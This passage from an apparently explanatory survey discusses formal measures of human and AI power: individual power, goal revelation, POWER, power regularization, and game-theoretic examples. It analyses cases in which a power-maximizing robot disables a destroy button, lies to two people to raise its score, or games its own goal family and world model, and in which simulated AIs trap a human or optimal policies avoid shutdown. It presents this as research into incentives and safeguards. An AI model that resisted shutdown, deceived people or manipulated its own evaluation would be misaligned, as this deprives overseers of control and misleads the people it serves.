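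The results for off-switches are more worrying. Destroying the robot would end its help for good, so in most cases it disables a destroy button and leaves a pause button working. In a numerical example, the robot's help raises the effective number of goals a person can attain from 90 to 100, and the pause button counts as one more. The robot keeps that button working only if it expects to be paused less than about one step in 11. This limit is lower for a more useful robot. If its help raised the number from 50 to 100, the same formula would give a limit of about one step in 100.

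People most need an off-switch when a robot is wrong about how much it helps, but this calculation assumes the robot's estimate is correct. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that it may break down or start to minimise human power. That would give it a reason to avoid making people depend on it, and presumably also a reason to leave them a way to stop it.

The robot may also have a reason to deceive. In an example from the 2025 paper, Ann and Ben each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each succeeds 75% of the time. If neither does, each succeeds 17% of the time. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds 33% of the time and the other always succeeds. Each therefore does better by doing the opposite of what the other does. With correct beliefs, one of them ends up succeeding 33% of the time. If the robot convinces each that the other won't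 cooperate, both cooperate and succeed 75% of the time. With an exponent of 2 and ξ = 1, the lie raises the aggregate from −3.32 to −1.83 bits. A penalty on the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts could discourage this.

The measure can also make a robot cautious about enabling self-harm. If a person can attain about 100 goals, a far-sighted robot gives them a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance of their taking it at any step is below about one in a million.

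The same paper tested the objective in a single gridworld. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of the map, and the robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn from the objective, but opening a door to new cells would also raise empowerment or a plain count of reachable states. The experiment had only one person and no orders to confirm, so it did not test the features that distinguish this measure from others.

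### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Three months after the 2026 paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed how individual power relates to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose a person pursues one of N equally likely goals, and an observer who doesn't know which one watches the states that follow. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and this sequence of states, or how much the observer learns about the goal on average. It can't exceed log₂ N.

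Their theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

Realised influence is the closed-loop form of effective empowerment. Empowerment is closed-loop here too, and both take the whole trajectory as the output. The floor depends on individual power through e, an upper limit on the observer's error rate:

B = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I / N

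H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. B is zero if e is at least (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing.

If the observer guesses whichever goal the trajectory satisfies, the guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. The first inequality then follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that gives the minimum information needed to guess that well. The second holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't carry more information about the goal than the actions put into it. The third holds because effective empowerment never exceeds empowerment.

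In the earlier example, a choice between left and right comes out wrong 10% of the time. If the person's goal is one of the two sides, each capability is 0.9. With exponent 1, all four quantities, including the floor and the empowerment, equal 0.53 bits. With exponent 2, the floor drops to 0.30 bits and the other three stay the same.

The first inequality requires that no trajectory satisfy two goals. Otherwise the woman with the porters would be a counterexample, since no one can tell from her route which room she wanted. The paper therefore counts a goal as attained only if it is the first one the trajectory reaches. Only the first room then counts for her, so her individual power is 0 bits and the lower bound is zero.

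### Influence over things nobody wants

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment with an example in which a person is in a hall with four doors and a board of seven switches. The person's goal is to enter one of the four rooms, and they have three steps to do it. The robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond.

If the switches respond, the person can flip any of the seven or wait at each of the three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable trajectories. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps or stay in the hall, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13.

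| | Switches respond | Doors respond |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals the person can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would keep every door shut. It would make the same choice if it counted only final states instead of trajectories, because the board can end in 64 settings and the person can end in only five places. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

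The board is useless only under the chosen goal family. A keyboard is also a board of switches, and plenty of people want particular settings of it. If every state of this small world counted as a goal, individual power would also be higher for the board, at 6 bits versus 2.32. The example therefore supports specifying what people might want, and the measure is a good guide only if that specification is good.

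### Revealing a goal without granting it

Goal revelation fails differently, because it can stay high even when a person never gets what they want. Suppose a machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It works 90% of the time and otherwise shows the same error message whichever button was pressed. An observer learns the customer's goal whenever a drink comes out, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped, any drink that comes out is the wrong one, but an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from it. Goal revelation therefore stays at 0.9 bits, while both capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0 and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

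Empowerment also does not reflect whether a choice always produces the wrong outcome. The example holds the customer's behaviour fixed, but a real customer would soon learn to press the other button. The problem is more serious when people use a system only once, can't see what went wrong, or face an assistant that keeps changing what each choice does. An assistant trained to maximise goal revelation would have no reason to avoid these situations.

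### Fifty thousand random states

To compare the quantities in worlds not designed to make them differ, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chose among eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to reach their goal.

Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. This ordering held in all 50,000 states, but because it is a proven theorem, the result mainly checks the code. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of the uncertainty that remained, 1.687 bits arose because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and 0.138 bits because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

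The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The states with the most goal revelation and the highest floor coincided in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so the paper understates this agreement when it compares it to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The three measures are decent substitutes for one another in worlds like these, where a person might want any of the outcomes and no connections are reversed.

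### A floor for monitoring deployed systems

The capabilities in individual power concern goals people might pursue, including many they never do, so a log of behaviour can't supply them. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a second lower bound on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, which also allows goals to overlap. It needs the share p of sessions in which users attain the goal they were pursuing, and the average number K of goals that a session satisfies, intended or not. With N possible goals, q = K/N is the success rate that chance alone would give:

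goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose an assistant handles 20 kinds of request, and an average session satisfies two of them, so q is 10%. The floor is 1.97 bits if users succeed 80% of the time, 0.45 bits if they succeed 40% of the time, and zero if they succeed 10% of the time. For the woman with the porters, p and q are both 1, so the floor is also zero.

A falling floor could warn that users are losing their ability to get what they want, but it can mislead on its own. If the assistant began to make every request fail, success would fall to 0% and the floor would rise again, to 0.15 bits, because reliable failure also carries information about the goal. Anyone monitoring the system also has to check whether p is above or below q.

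The bound also assumes that all goals are equally common, but real requests aren't. Suppose 80% of users want one of the 20 things, and the assistant does that thing every time without reading the request. Then p is 80% and q is 5%, and the formula gives 2.75 bits, although the assistant's actions carry no information about any user's goal. Weighting the log so that each kind of request counts equally lowers p to 5% and the bound to zero. Weighting can't restore requests that users have stopped making because the assistant never fulfils them, and the success rate rises when those requests disappear from the log.

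Someone also has to label which goal each user was pursuing and whether they attained it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want the floor used only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for its score would give it an incentive to corrupt the measurement.

### Who chooses the goals and models the person

Measuring a person's individual power requires choosing a family of possible goals and predicting how the person would pursue each of them, instead of learning what the person wants.

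The first choice raises the same problem as the red and blue buses. Suppose the set of goals contains "own a car" in 1,000 colours and "see my children" once. If a person who can attain all 1,001 goals loses contact with their children, the measure falls by only 0.0014 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the measure. They hope to derive goals from what language models have learned about people in general, or to avoid the choice by treating every state as a goal. Treating every state as a goal would again assign a high value to the board of switches. They also mention weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, which would help in the example of the children but requires the beliefs about actual goals that the approach was meant to avoid.

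A mistaken model of the person can do just as much harm. Suppose the robot offers the 19-option menu, assuming the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other, when they are only 5 times as likely. The robot records 2.40 bits, but the person gets what they want 22% of the time, and the correct value is −0.16 bits. A four-option menu would have given them 0.64 bits.

If the robot helps build its own world model, it can introduce such errors to raise its score, by assuming that people are more capable than they are or by adopting a family of goals that are easy to attain. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and ask for independent attempts to break the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

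Using the measure as a limit instead of a target lowers the stakes. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that serves its user in the ordinary way but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce everyone's aggregate power in the long run. It would gain nothing from pushing the score above the limit. It could still approve a harmful action if it overestimated what people would be able to do afterwards, so someone other than the robot would have to supply the goal family and the model of the person.

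## Power in games and how it can be limited

Individual power depends on how a person would actually pursue each goal, including any mistakes they would make. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* introduced a different measure, POWER, which is calculated as if the agent always acts optimally for whatever goal it has. The name is capitalized to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense. The paper defines POWER for a single agent, and later work extended it to games, where one player's POWER depends on how the others play.

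### What one agent could attain

A goal here is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Let V(s) be the largest total reward that the agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. Then:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)], averaged over many reward functions R

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the rest into an average reward per step. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing similar attainable totals.

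Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, it picks the better of the two, which averages 0.67. If it can reach any of k states within one step and stay there, POWER is k/(k + 1).

| States within reach | Option count | POWER |
|---|---|---|
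| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.91 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.99 |

The option count grows by one bit each time the number of states doubles, but POWER can't exceed 1 here, so the hundredth state adds almost nothing to it. POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. For example, if the only possible goal were to be switched off, the off state would have the most POWER.

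### Why keeping options open is usually optimal

Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen, go to the hall or switch itself off, and must then stay in that state. Each reward function gives these three states 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the off state 3 points, so switching off is optimal for a third of these reward functions, and going to one of the rooms is optimal for the rest. With 99 rooms, switching off would be optimal for only 1%.

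The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* generalise this argument. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same arrangement. Suppose also that no third action leads to the same futures. Then every reward function that makes the second action optimal has a counterpart that makes the first optimal, which we get by swapping the rewards of the corresponding states. So across all the ways of assigning a reward function's values to states, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. This is the meaning of "tend to" in the paper's claim that optimal policies tend to keep options open.

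The paper extends the result to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, in many environments where shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. In Pac-Man, for example, optimal policies tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most reward functions do not resemble the game's score.

### What the theorems leave open

"Most" here means that every reassignment counts equally. Designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling them, and the paper acknowledges that they usually try to specify a good one. The theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) finds similar tendencies in many ways of making decisions besides optimal policies, as long as they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect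 them from one set of outcomes to another.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. That fear requires agents willing to pursue power even when doing so is catastrophic for everyone else, whereas the theorems are about preserving options and avoiding shutdown. Similarly, he says, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but not enough to make him rob a bank. An agent with a lot of POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit people.

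Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment about how the theorems count states. It replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that optimal policies tend to enter it, so we could solve the shutdown problem by offering agents a Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, we are no longer counting states, and we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state either.

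This is the red and blue bus problem again. Agents may well care about the differences between futures outside Dreamland, which would make them more likely to avoid shutdown, but that is a claim about what agents value and doesn't follow from the theorems.

Tarsney offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. He doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk, and he thinks it is unclear whether undesirable tendencies will be hard to remove from AI systems.

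The 2021 paper conjectures that far-sighted optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but says there is no formal understanding yet of whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

### POWER in a game

In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games in a project that Alexander Turner mentored. Each player first learns their own goal, which comes from a distribution that everyone knows. All players then act at the same moment. A player's POWER is the best expected payoff they could get against the others' current strategies, averaged over the goals they might have:

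POWERᵢ = E[max fᵢ(a)], with the maximum over player i's actions a

Here fᵢ(a) is the payoff that player i expects from action a, given their goal. As with empowerment, we can't calculate this without specifying what the other players do. A player has the most POWER the game allows when their teammates follow every instruction, and the least when their teammates sabotage everything. The player's current strategy makes no difference, because POWER measures what they could get by switching to the best one.

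The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number c. It states that total POWER is never below c, and that it equals c exactly when everyone is playing a best response. The proof is short:

1. Let uᵢ be the payoff that player i expects from their current strategy. This is an average over the actions they might take, so their best action does at least as well. POWERᵢ is therefore at least uᵢ.
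2. The payoffs add up to c whatever happens, so the expected payoffs uᵢ also add up to c.
3. Adding the first inequality over all players shows that total POWER is at least c.
4. The total equals c only if POWERᵢ = uᵢ for every player, since none of the gaps can be negative. Everyone is then playing a best response, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

The excess over c is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy while the others stay as they are.

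In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 point from Ben if the sides match, and he wins 1 point from her if they differ, so c is 0.

| Ann's strategy | Ben's strategy | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows heads 75% of the time | Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always shows heads | Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
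| Always shows heads | Always shows heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the only equilibrium. In the third row, Ben has a POWER of 1 because he could win every round by showing tails. But he is still tossing his coin, so on average neither player wins anything. In the last row, both have a POWER of 1 although Ann wins every time. Each player's POWER is calculated with the other player's strategy held fixed, which is also why Ann and Ben could each have a full bit of control over the same light.

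### Whether the result is obvious

One commenter objected that the post formalized an idea he found obvious, that when one side plays a zero-sum game better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had not found it obvious. He had expected total POWER to be constant in every zero-sum game, whatever the players did, and at first he didn't believe the theorem. He also valued having a proof that uses the same notion of power as the single-agent results. The commenter reread the proof and became somewhat more interested, but pointed out that the definition raises the hard problem of finding out what strategies the other players follow.

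Another commenter disliked the implication that the players have more POWER in total the worse they all play. The reply was that better play leaves less to exploit and that our intuitions about power are wrong here. An opponent's mistakes do create opportunities, which is what POWER measures, but it is misleading to say that everyone has more power when everyone is playing badly.

Stavrianos draws a broader conclusion from the theorem, that as agents get better at taking their opportunities, one player's POWER increasingly comes at another's expense. He calls this power-scarcity. The theorem supports it in the limit, because at equilibrium each player's POWER is their expected payoff, and those payoffs add up to a constant. But the theorem doesn't support it before players reach equilibrium. When Ann starts favouring heads in the second row of the table, Ben gains POWER and she loses none.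 The theorem also assumes the most extreme conflict of interest possible, which few real situations involve.

Stavrianos and Turner suspected that players with identical payoffs would be at the other extreme, each with the most POWER that any behaviour by the others could give them. This is true only if the players can also coordinate on the best way of reaching their shared goal. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet, and both get 1 point for meeting at the café, 2 for meeting in the park and nothing for missing each other. If both are going to the café, neither can do better by changing plans alone, so each has a POWER of 1. Each would have a POWER of 2 if the other were going to the park.

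Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's post. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals, because rewards during training often act more like a setting for how much the system learns from each example. Any prediction about trained agents depends on whether reward functions specify their goals, although the theorem about games does not.

### A person and a fast learner in a maze

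Few pairs of agents have exactly opposite goals. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied a simulated human and a simulated AI whose goals had nothing to do with each other. Games can have several equilibria, so they avoided having to choose one by letting the agents learn in turn:

1. They drew a reward function for each agent, with an independent random reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of the two agents' positions.
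2. They found the human's best policy while the AI moved at random.
3. They froze that policy and found the AI's best response to it.
4. They let the two policies run from every starting state and averaged each agent's future reward over many draws. These averages are the agents' POWER in that state.

This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than a person that the person seems not to change. The AI's POWER is its best achievable reward, as in the original definition. The human's POWER is lower than the human's best achievable reward, because it measures how well habits learned without a capable AI work once the AI has adapted to them.

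Harris and Suo then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across states. A negative correlation means that one agent tends to have little POWER in the states where the other has a lot. On a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation was 1 when both agents had the same reward function and about −0.5 when their rewards were unrelated. It reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, so in that small world the AI's goals had to be somewhat like the human's to avoid a conflict over positions.

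The larger experiments used a maze of 31 cells and gave the agents unrelated goals. In one version, the agents could pass through each other. In the other, they could not occupy the same cell, so each could block the other's way. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
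| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The agents' POWER was opposed in all four cases. When the agents were short-sighted and could share a cell, the human had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI stood in a dead end. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

Blocking, which prevented the agents from sharing a cell, reduced the opposition between short-sighted agents because it gave them a common interest in staying apart. In one state, the AI stood in a corridor next to the human. In another, it stood at a junction further away. The human's POWER was higher in the first state (0.680 against 0.653) when they could share a cell, and higher in the second (0.651 against 0.640) when they couldn't. The AI also had less POWER when they were adjacent.

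For far-sighted agents, blocking made the opposition stronger. The AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze by standing at the exit. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the states where it was close enough to do this, and the human's was low there. Harris and Suo report that signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as they raised γ above about 0.9.

Agents that can walk through each other are still opposed because the first step of the procedure makes rewards depend on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position, the correlation would be exactly zero in the version where they can share a cell. The left-hand column therefore shows the result for two agents that care about everything, including each other's position, and have unrelated preferences. These assumptions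 aren't a neutral default, though they may fairly describe two agents with large ambitions in a small world.

The human's frozen policy also exaggerates the conflict, because a real person who kept getting trapped in a corridor would stop going there. Harris and Suo describe their results as anecdotal examples selected from hundreds of experiments, and don't claim to have studied the effect systematically. Harris later announced the release of their code as POWERplay, so others can vary these assumptions. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' grids show that a conflict over control doesn't require a self-interested AI.

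### Power as the harm another agent can do

POWER measures what a player could gain, but for a team it can be more useful to know what each member could lose because of someone else. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of workers who can each make a product alone or form an assembly line, which is faster but stops if any one worker stops.

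Agent j's power over agent i can be defined as the most that j can lower i's expected reward with a single action. The baseline is the reward i expects when everyone follows their usual policy, and j returns to its usual policy after that one action. If i loses the same 10 points whichever action j takes, then j has no power over i.

Each agent then maximises a regularised score, in which λ determines how much power matters:

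score = task reward − λ × (the other agent's power over it, added up over time)

A small game shows the trade-off. The table gives your payoff, and the other player's options are the same as yours.

| Your action | The other plays X or Y | The other plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

If you play X, the other player has a power of 3 over you, since they could cut your payoff from 3 to 0, but they have no power over you if you play Y. If your score is your payoff minus λ times their power, X scores 3 − 3λ and Y scores 2, so Y scores higher once λ exceeds 1/3. The other player can only attack by playing Z, which always gives them nothing, so a sensible opponent would never do it. Playing Y protects you against opponents who malfunction, turn hostile or acquire different incentives.

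Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state the agents could reach, including those they never reach when everyone behaves as expected. Suppose the penalty applied only at the start and persuaded the workers to work separately. If one of them then failed, nothing would discourage the others from forming an assembly line, and they would begin to rely on a colleague just after learning that he or she was unreliable.

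### Why an equilibrium exists

If every agent adjusts its behaviour to limit the others' power, Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium at which they all stop adjusting. The theorem applies to finite games in which a player's expected payoff is an average of fixed payoffs, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The penalty on other agents' power doesn't fit this form because it depends on the policies themselves.

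Li and Dennis therefore construct an ordinary game with the same scores. With probability p, an adversary takes over one of the other players for a single step and does as much damage as possible. In the small game, someone who plays X expects (1 − p) × 3 + p × 0 = 3 − 3p, which is the regularised score with λ = p. Nash's theorem applies to the new game, whose equilibria are also equilibria under the penalty.

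For longer games, the published proof works backwards from the last step. It gives the harm at each step a weight of λ/T, where T is the number of steps, but then treats this weight as λ, so the two games match exactly only when T is 1. A more direct argument avoids the problem. If we hold later behaviour fixed, mixing two choices in a given state never scores worse than the average of their scores. A standard extension of Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in that state, and we can repeat the argument for each earlier state. With the resulting strategies, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour in any single state, although it might still gain by changing it in several states together.

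### Two ways to train for it

Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) is a training method based on the constructed game. At each step, with probability λ, an adversary replaces the partner's action with a harmful one, and the agent learns to cope. The method is simple but works poorly when λ is small, because the agent gets few examples of harmful actions. If λ is 0.0001 and an episode has 105 steps, the adversary acts in only about one episode in 95.

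Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) instead calculates at every step how much harm the partner could do, and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward. This gives the agent constant feedback, but it requires a simulator that can go back and try a different action. To save time, both methods train a second neural network to find the most harmful action. Replacing this network with a search through every action made little difference to PRIM's results.

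Both methods found the best action in two small games for every value of λ tested. The main experiments used a version of the cooking game Overcooked, with one cook who can reach only onions and another who can reach only tomatoes. A soup needs three of the same ingredient, and nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot. Each cook has a private pot some distance away, and they share a closer one. In the time available, they can make 9 soups if one of them uses the shared pot, 8 if both use their private pots and 7 if they form an assembly line. But the 9-soup plan takes one cook past the other's pot, where a single wrong ingredient would spoil the soup.

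The table shows results with λ = 0.25, averaged over five training runs. The power figures can exceed the task reward because they sum the possible harm at every step, and so may count the same soup many times.

| Training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

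PRIM and SBPR each lowered the task reward by about 10%, roughly the difference between 9 soups and 8. PRIM reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60%. SBPR did about as well as PRIM for one cook and worse for the other.

### When one mistake is a disaster

In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that carries a penalty of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001, which amounts to assuming a one-in-10,000 chance that the partner takes a harmful action at each step.

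| Training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

PRIM again reduced the task reward by about 10%, but it removed almost all of the exposure. At the assumed failure rate, the risk of an explosion lowers the reward of agents trained only on the task by an average of 14 and 24 points, more than the roughly 10 points lost with PRIM. SBPR left the agents about as exposed as if they had ignored power. Its results also depended heavily on the training settings, and with some settings the agents used the slower assembly line instead, which can't cause an explosion.

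The gap between the first and third rows is large enough to make the comparison convincing, but the measure misses some dangers because it considers only a single harmful action. By this definition, a cook standing two steps from the other's pot has no power over it, even though the cook could walk over and spoil the soup. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work, and they tested only teams that share a single reward.

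With more than two agents, the score averages the others' power, so it doesn't distinguish concentrated power from dispersed power. If you have nine colleagues, the score is the same whether one could make you lose 9 points and the rest are harmless, or each could make you lose 1 point. A team that wanted to avoid single points of failure would have to give extra weight to the largest individual value.

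## When more options or more channels leave agents worse off

An agent acting alone can ignore an option it doesn't want, so one more option can hurt it only if it chooses badly. In a game, an option can hurt an agent that never uses it, because the other players know about the option and plan around it. A channel can also do harm by carrying a threat or letting someone lie.

### Giving up an option

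Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But the buyer could first make an enforceable bet with a third party that loses him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

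Economists often illustrate commitment with an entry game. An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and a second firm decides whether to enter. If the second firm enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war.

| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 4 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |

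The incumbent would like to scare the entrant off by threatening a price war. But once the entrant is in the market, fighting gives the incumbent 0 and accommodating gives it 2. The entrant foresees this and enters, so each gets 2.

Now suppose the incumbent signs a binding contract with its customers to undercut any rival, so it can no longer accommodate. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, so it stays out, and the incumbent gets 4. The incumbent's payoff has doubled, although its possible responses to entry have fallen from two (1 bit) to one (0 bits).

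Empowerment reflects only the lost option. If the entrant's policy is held fixed, removing one of the incumbent's actions can never raise the channel capacity, because the maximum is then taken over fewer possibilities. The incumbent's POWER, its best available payoff against the others' strategies, rises from 2 to 4, but only if we first work out that the entrant will now stay out. If we assume that it still enters, the incumbent's POWER falls from 2 to 0.

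The entrant also has to know about the contract. Schelling describes a commitment as a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side can't see it. If the entrant thinks there is a probability c that the incumbent can't accommodate, it expects 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c from entering, so it stays out only if c is above 2/3. If c is below 2/3, it enters, and an incumbent that has signed the contract gets 0 instead of 2.

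### Whether the ability to commit is itself an option

One reply is that the incumbent gained from an extra option, the ability to sign the contract, so a measure that included this ability would give the right answer.

We can test this by adding the contract to the game as an opening move. If the incumbent signs, the entrant stays out. If it doesn't, the entrant enters, and the incumbent can accommodate or fight. The incumbent can therefore bring about any of three outcomes, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit without the contract. So the reply is right about the value of the starting position, provided the horizon covers the whole game and we predict the entrant's responses correctly.

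Empowerment is still a poor guide to action here, because an agent that moves to whichever state has the most empowerment would never sign. It would have 0 bits of empowerment after signing and 1 bit after not signing.

The reply also fails when someone else removes the option. Suppose the incumbent can't commit to anything, but a new law treats sharing the market as collusion and bans it. The number of outcomes the incumbent can bring about falls from two to one, yet its payoff rises from 2 to 4. Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that denied instructors the power to change a recorded grade. The rule protected them from pressure, whether or not they would have chosen it.

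Giving both sides the ability to commit can hurt both. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make a firm offer then wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, the buyer may bind himself to $16,000 when the seller has already posted a letter binding herself to $19,000. They then can't make a deal, even if both would have accepted $17,500.

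### A new road that slows everyone down

In the entry game, the extra option hurt the firm that had it and helped its rival. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which an extra option hurts everyone.

Six drivers travel from home to work by either a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow road and a wide road. The narrow road takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and the wide road takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per car. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. With three cars on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

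The city then builds a short road between the midpoints of the two routes. Driving it takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every car. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones.

| Cars on the northern, new and southern routes | Northern route | New route | Southern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 3 | 83 minutes | – | 83 minutes |
| 2, 1, 3 | 82 minutes | 81 minutes | 93 minutes |
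| 2, 2, 2 | 92 minutes | 92 minutes | 92 minutes |

The first driver to try the new route saves 2 minutes but adds 10 minutes to every trip on the southern route. One of the southern drivers can then save a minute by switching too, which slows the northern route. After that, no driver can save time by being the only one to change routes, and every trip takes 9 minutes longer than before the city built the road.

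Each driver now has three routes instead of two, so the option count rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The new road also looks useful to each driver separately if the other five keep their old routes, just as Ann and Ben each seemed to have a full bit of control over their light. A single controller directing all six cars would lose nothing from the new road, because they could leave it empty.

Unlike the incumbent, a driver can't solve the problem by committing alone. A driver who swore never to use the new road would still take 92 minutes, but everyone gains if the city closes it.

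### What a biased adviser can convey

In the harbour master's case, the captain's habits limited how much of the available communication could matter. Conflicting interests can also limit it, even when the receiver pays full attention. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something relevant to a receiver's decision but prefers a somewhat different decision than the receiver does. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

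Suppose a department needs a budget of m, which could be anything from 0 to 1 million with equal probability. The head of the department knows m, and the finance director doesn't. The director chooses a budget y and wants it to equal m, while the head wants m plus a bias b. Their losses are:

Director: (y − m)²

Head: (y − m − b)²

Let b be 0.1, or 100,000. If the director believed every request, the head would ask for 100,000 too much. If the director always deducted 100,000, the head would add 200,000. Exact requests therefore can't be credible.

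Vague messages can be honest. Suppose the head says only "low" or "high", and the director sets the budget at the middle of the interval that each word stands for. At the cut-off between the intervals, the head must be indifferent between the two budgets, so the head's ideal budget there is halfway between them. Otherwise, some requests near the cut-off would be dishonest. This condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

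With a bias of 0.1, the upper interval is 0.4 longer than the lower one, so their lengths are 0.7 and 0.3. The head says "low" if m is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the director sets the budget at 0.15 or 0.65. At the cut-off, the head's ideal is 0.4, halfway between the two budgets. A third interval wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest had almost no length, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. The head can therefore convey at most 0.88 bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

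| Bias | Number of intervals | Most the head can convey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 bits |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 bits |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 bits |
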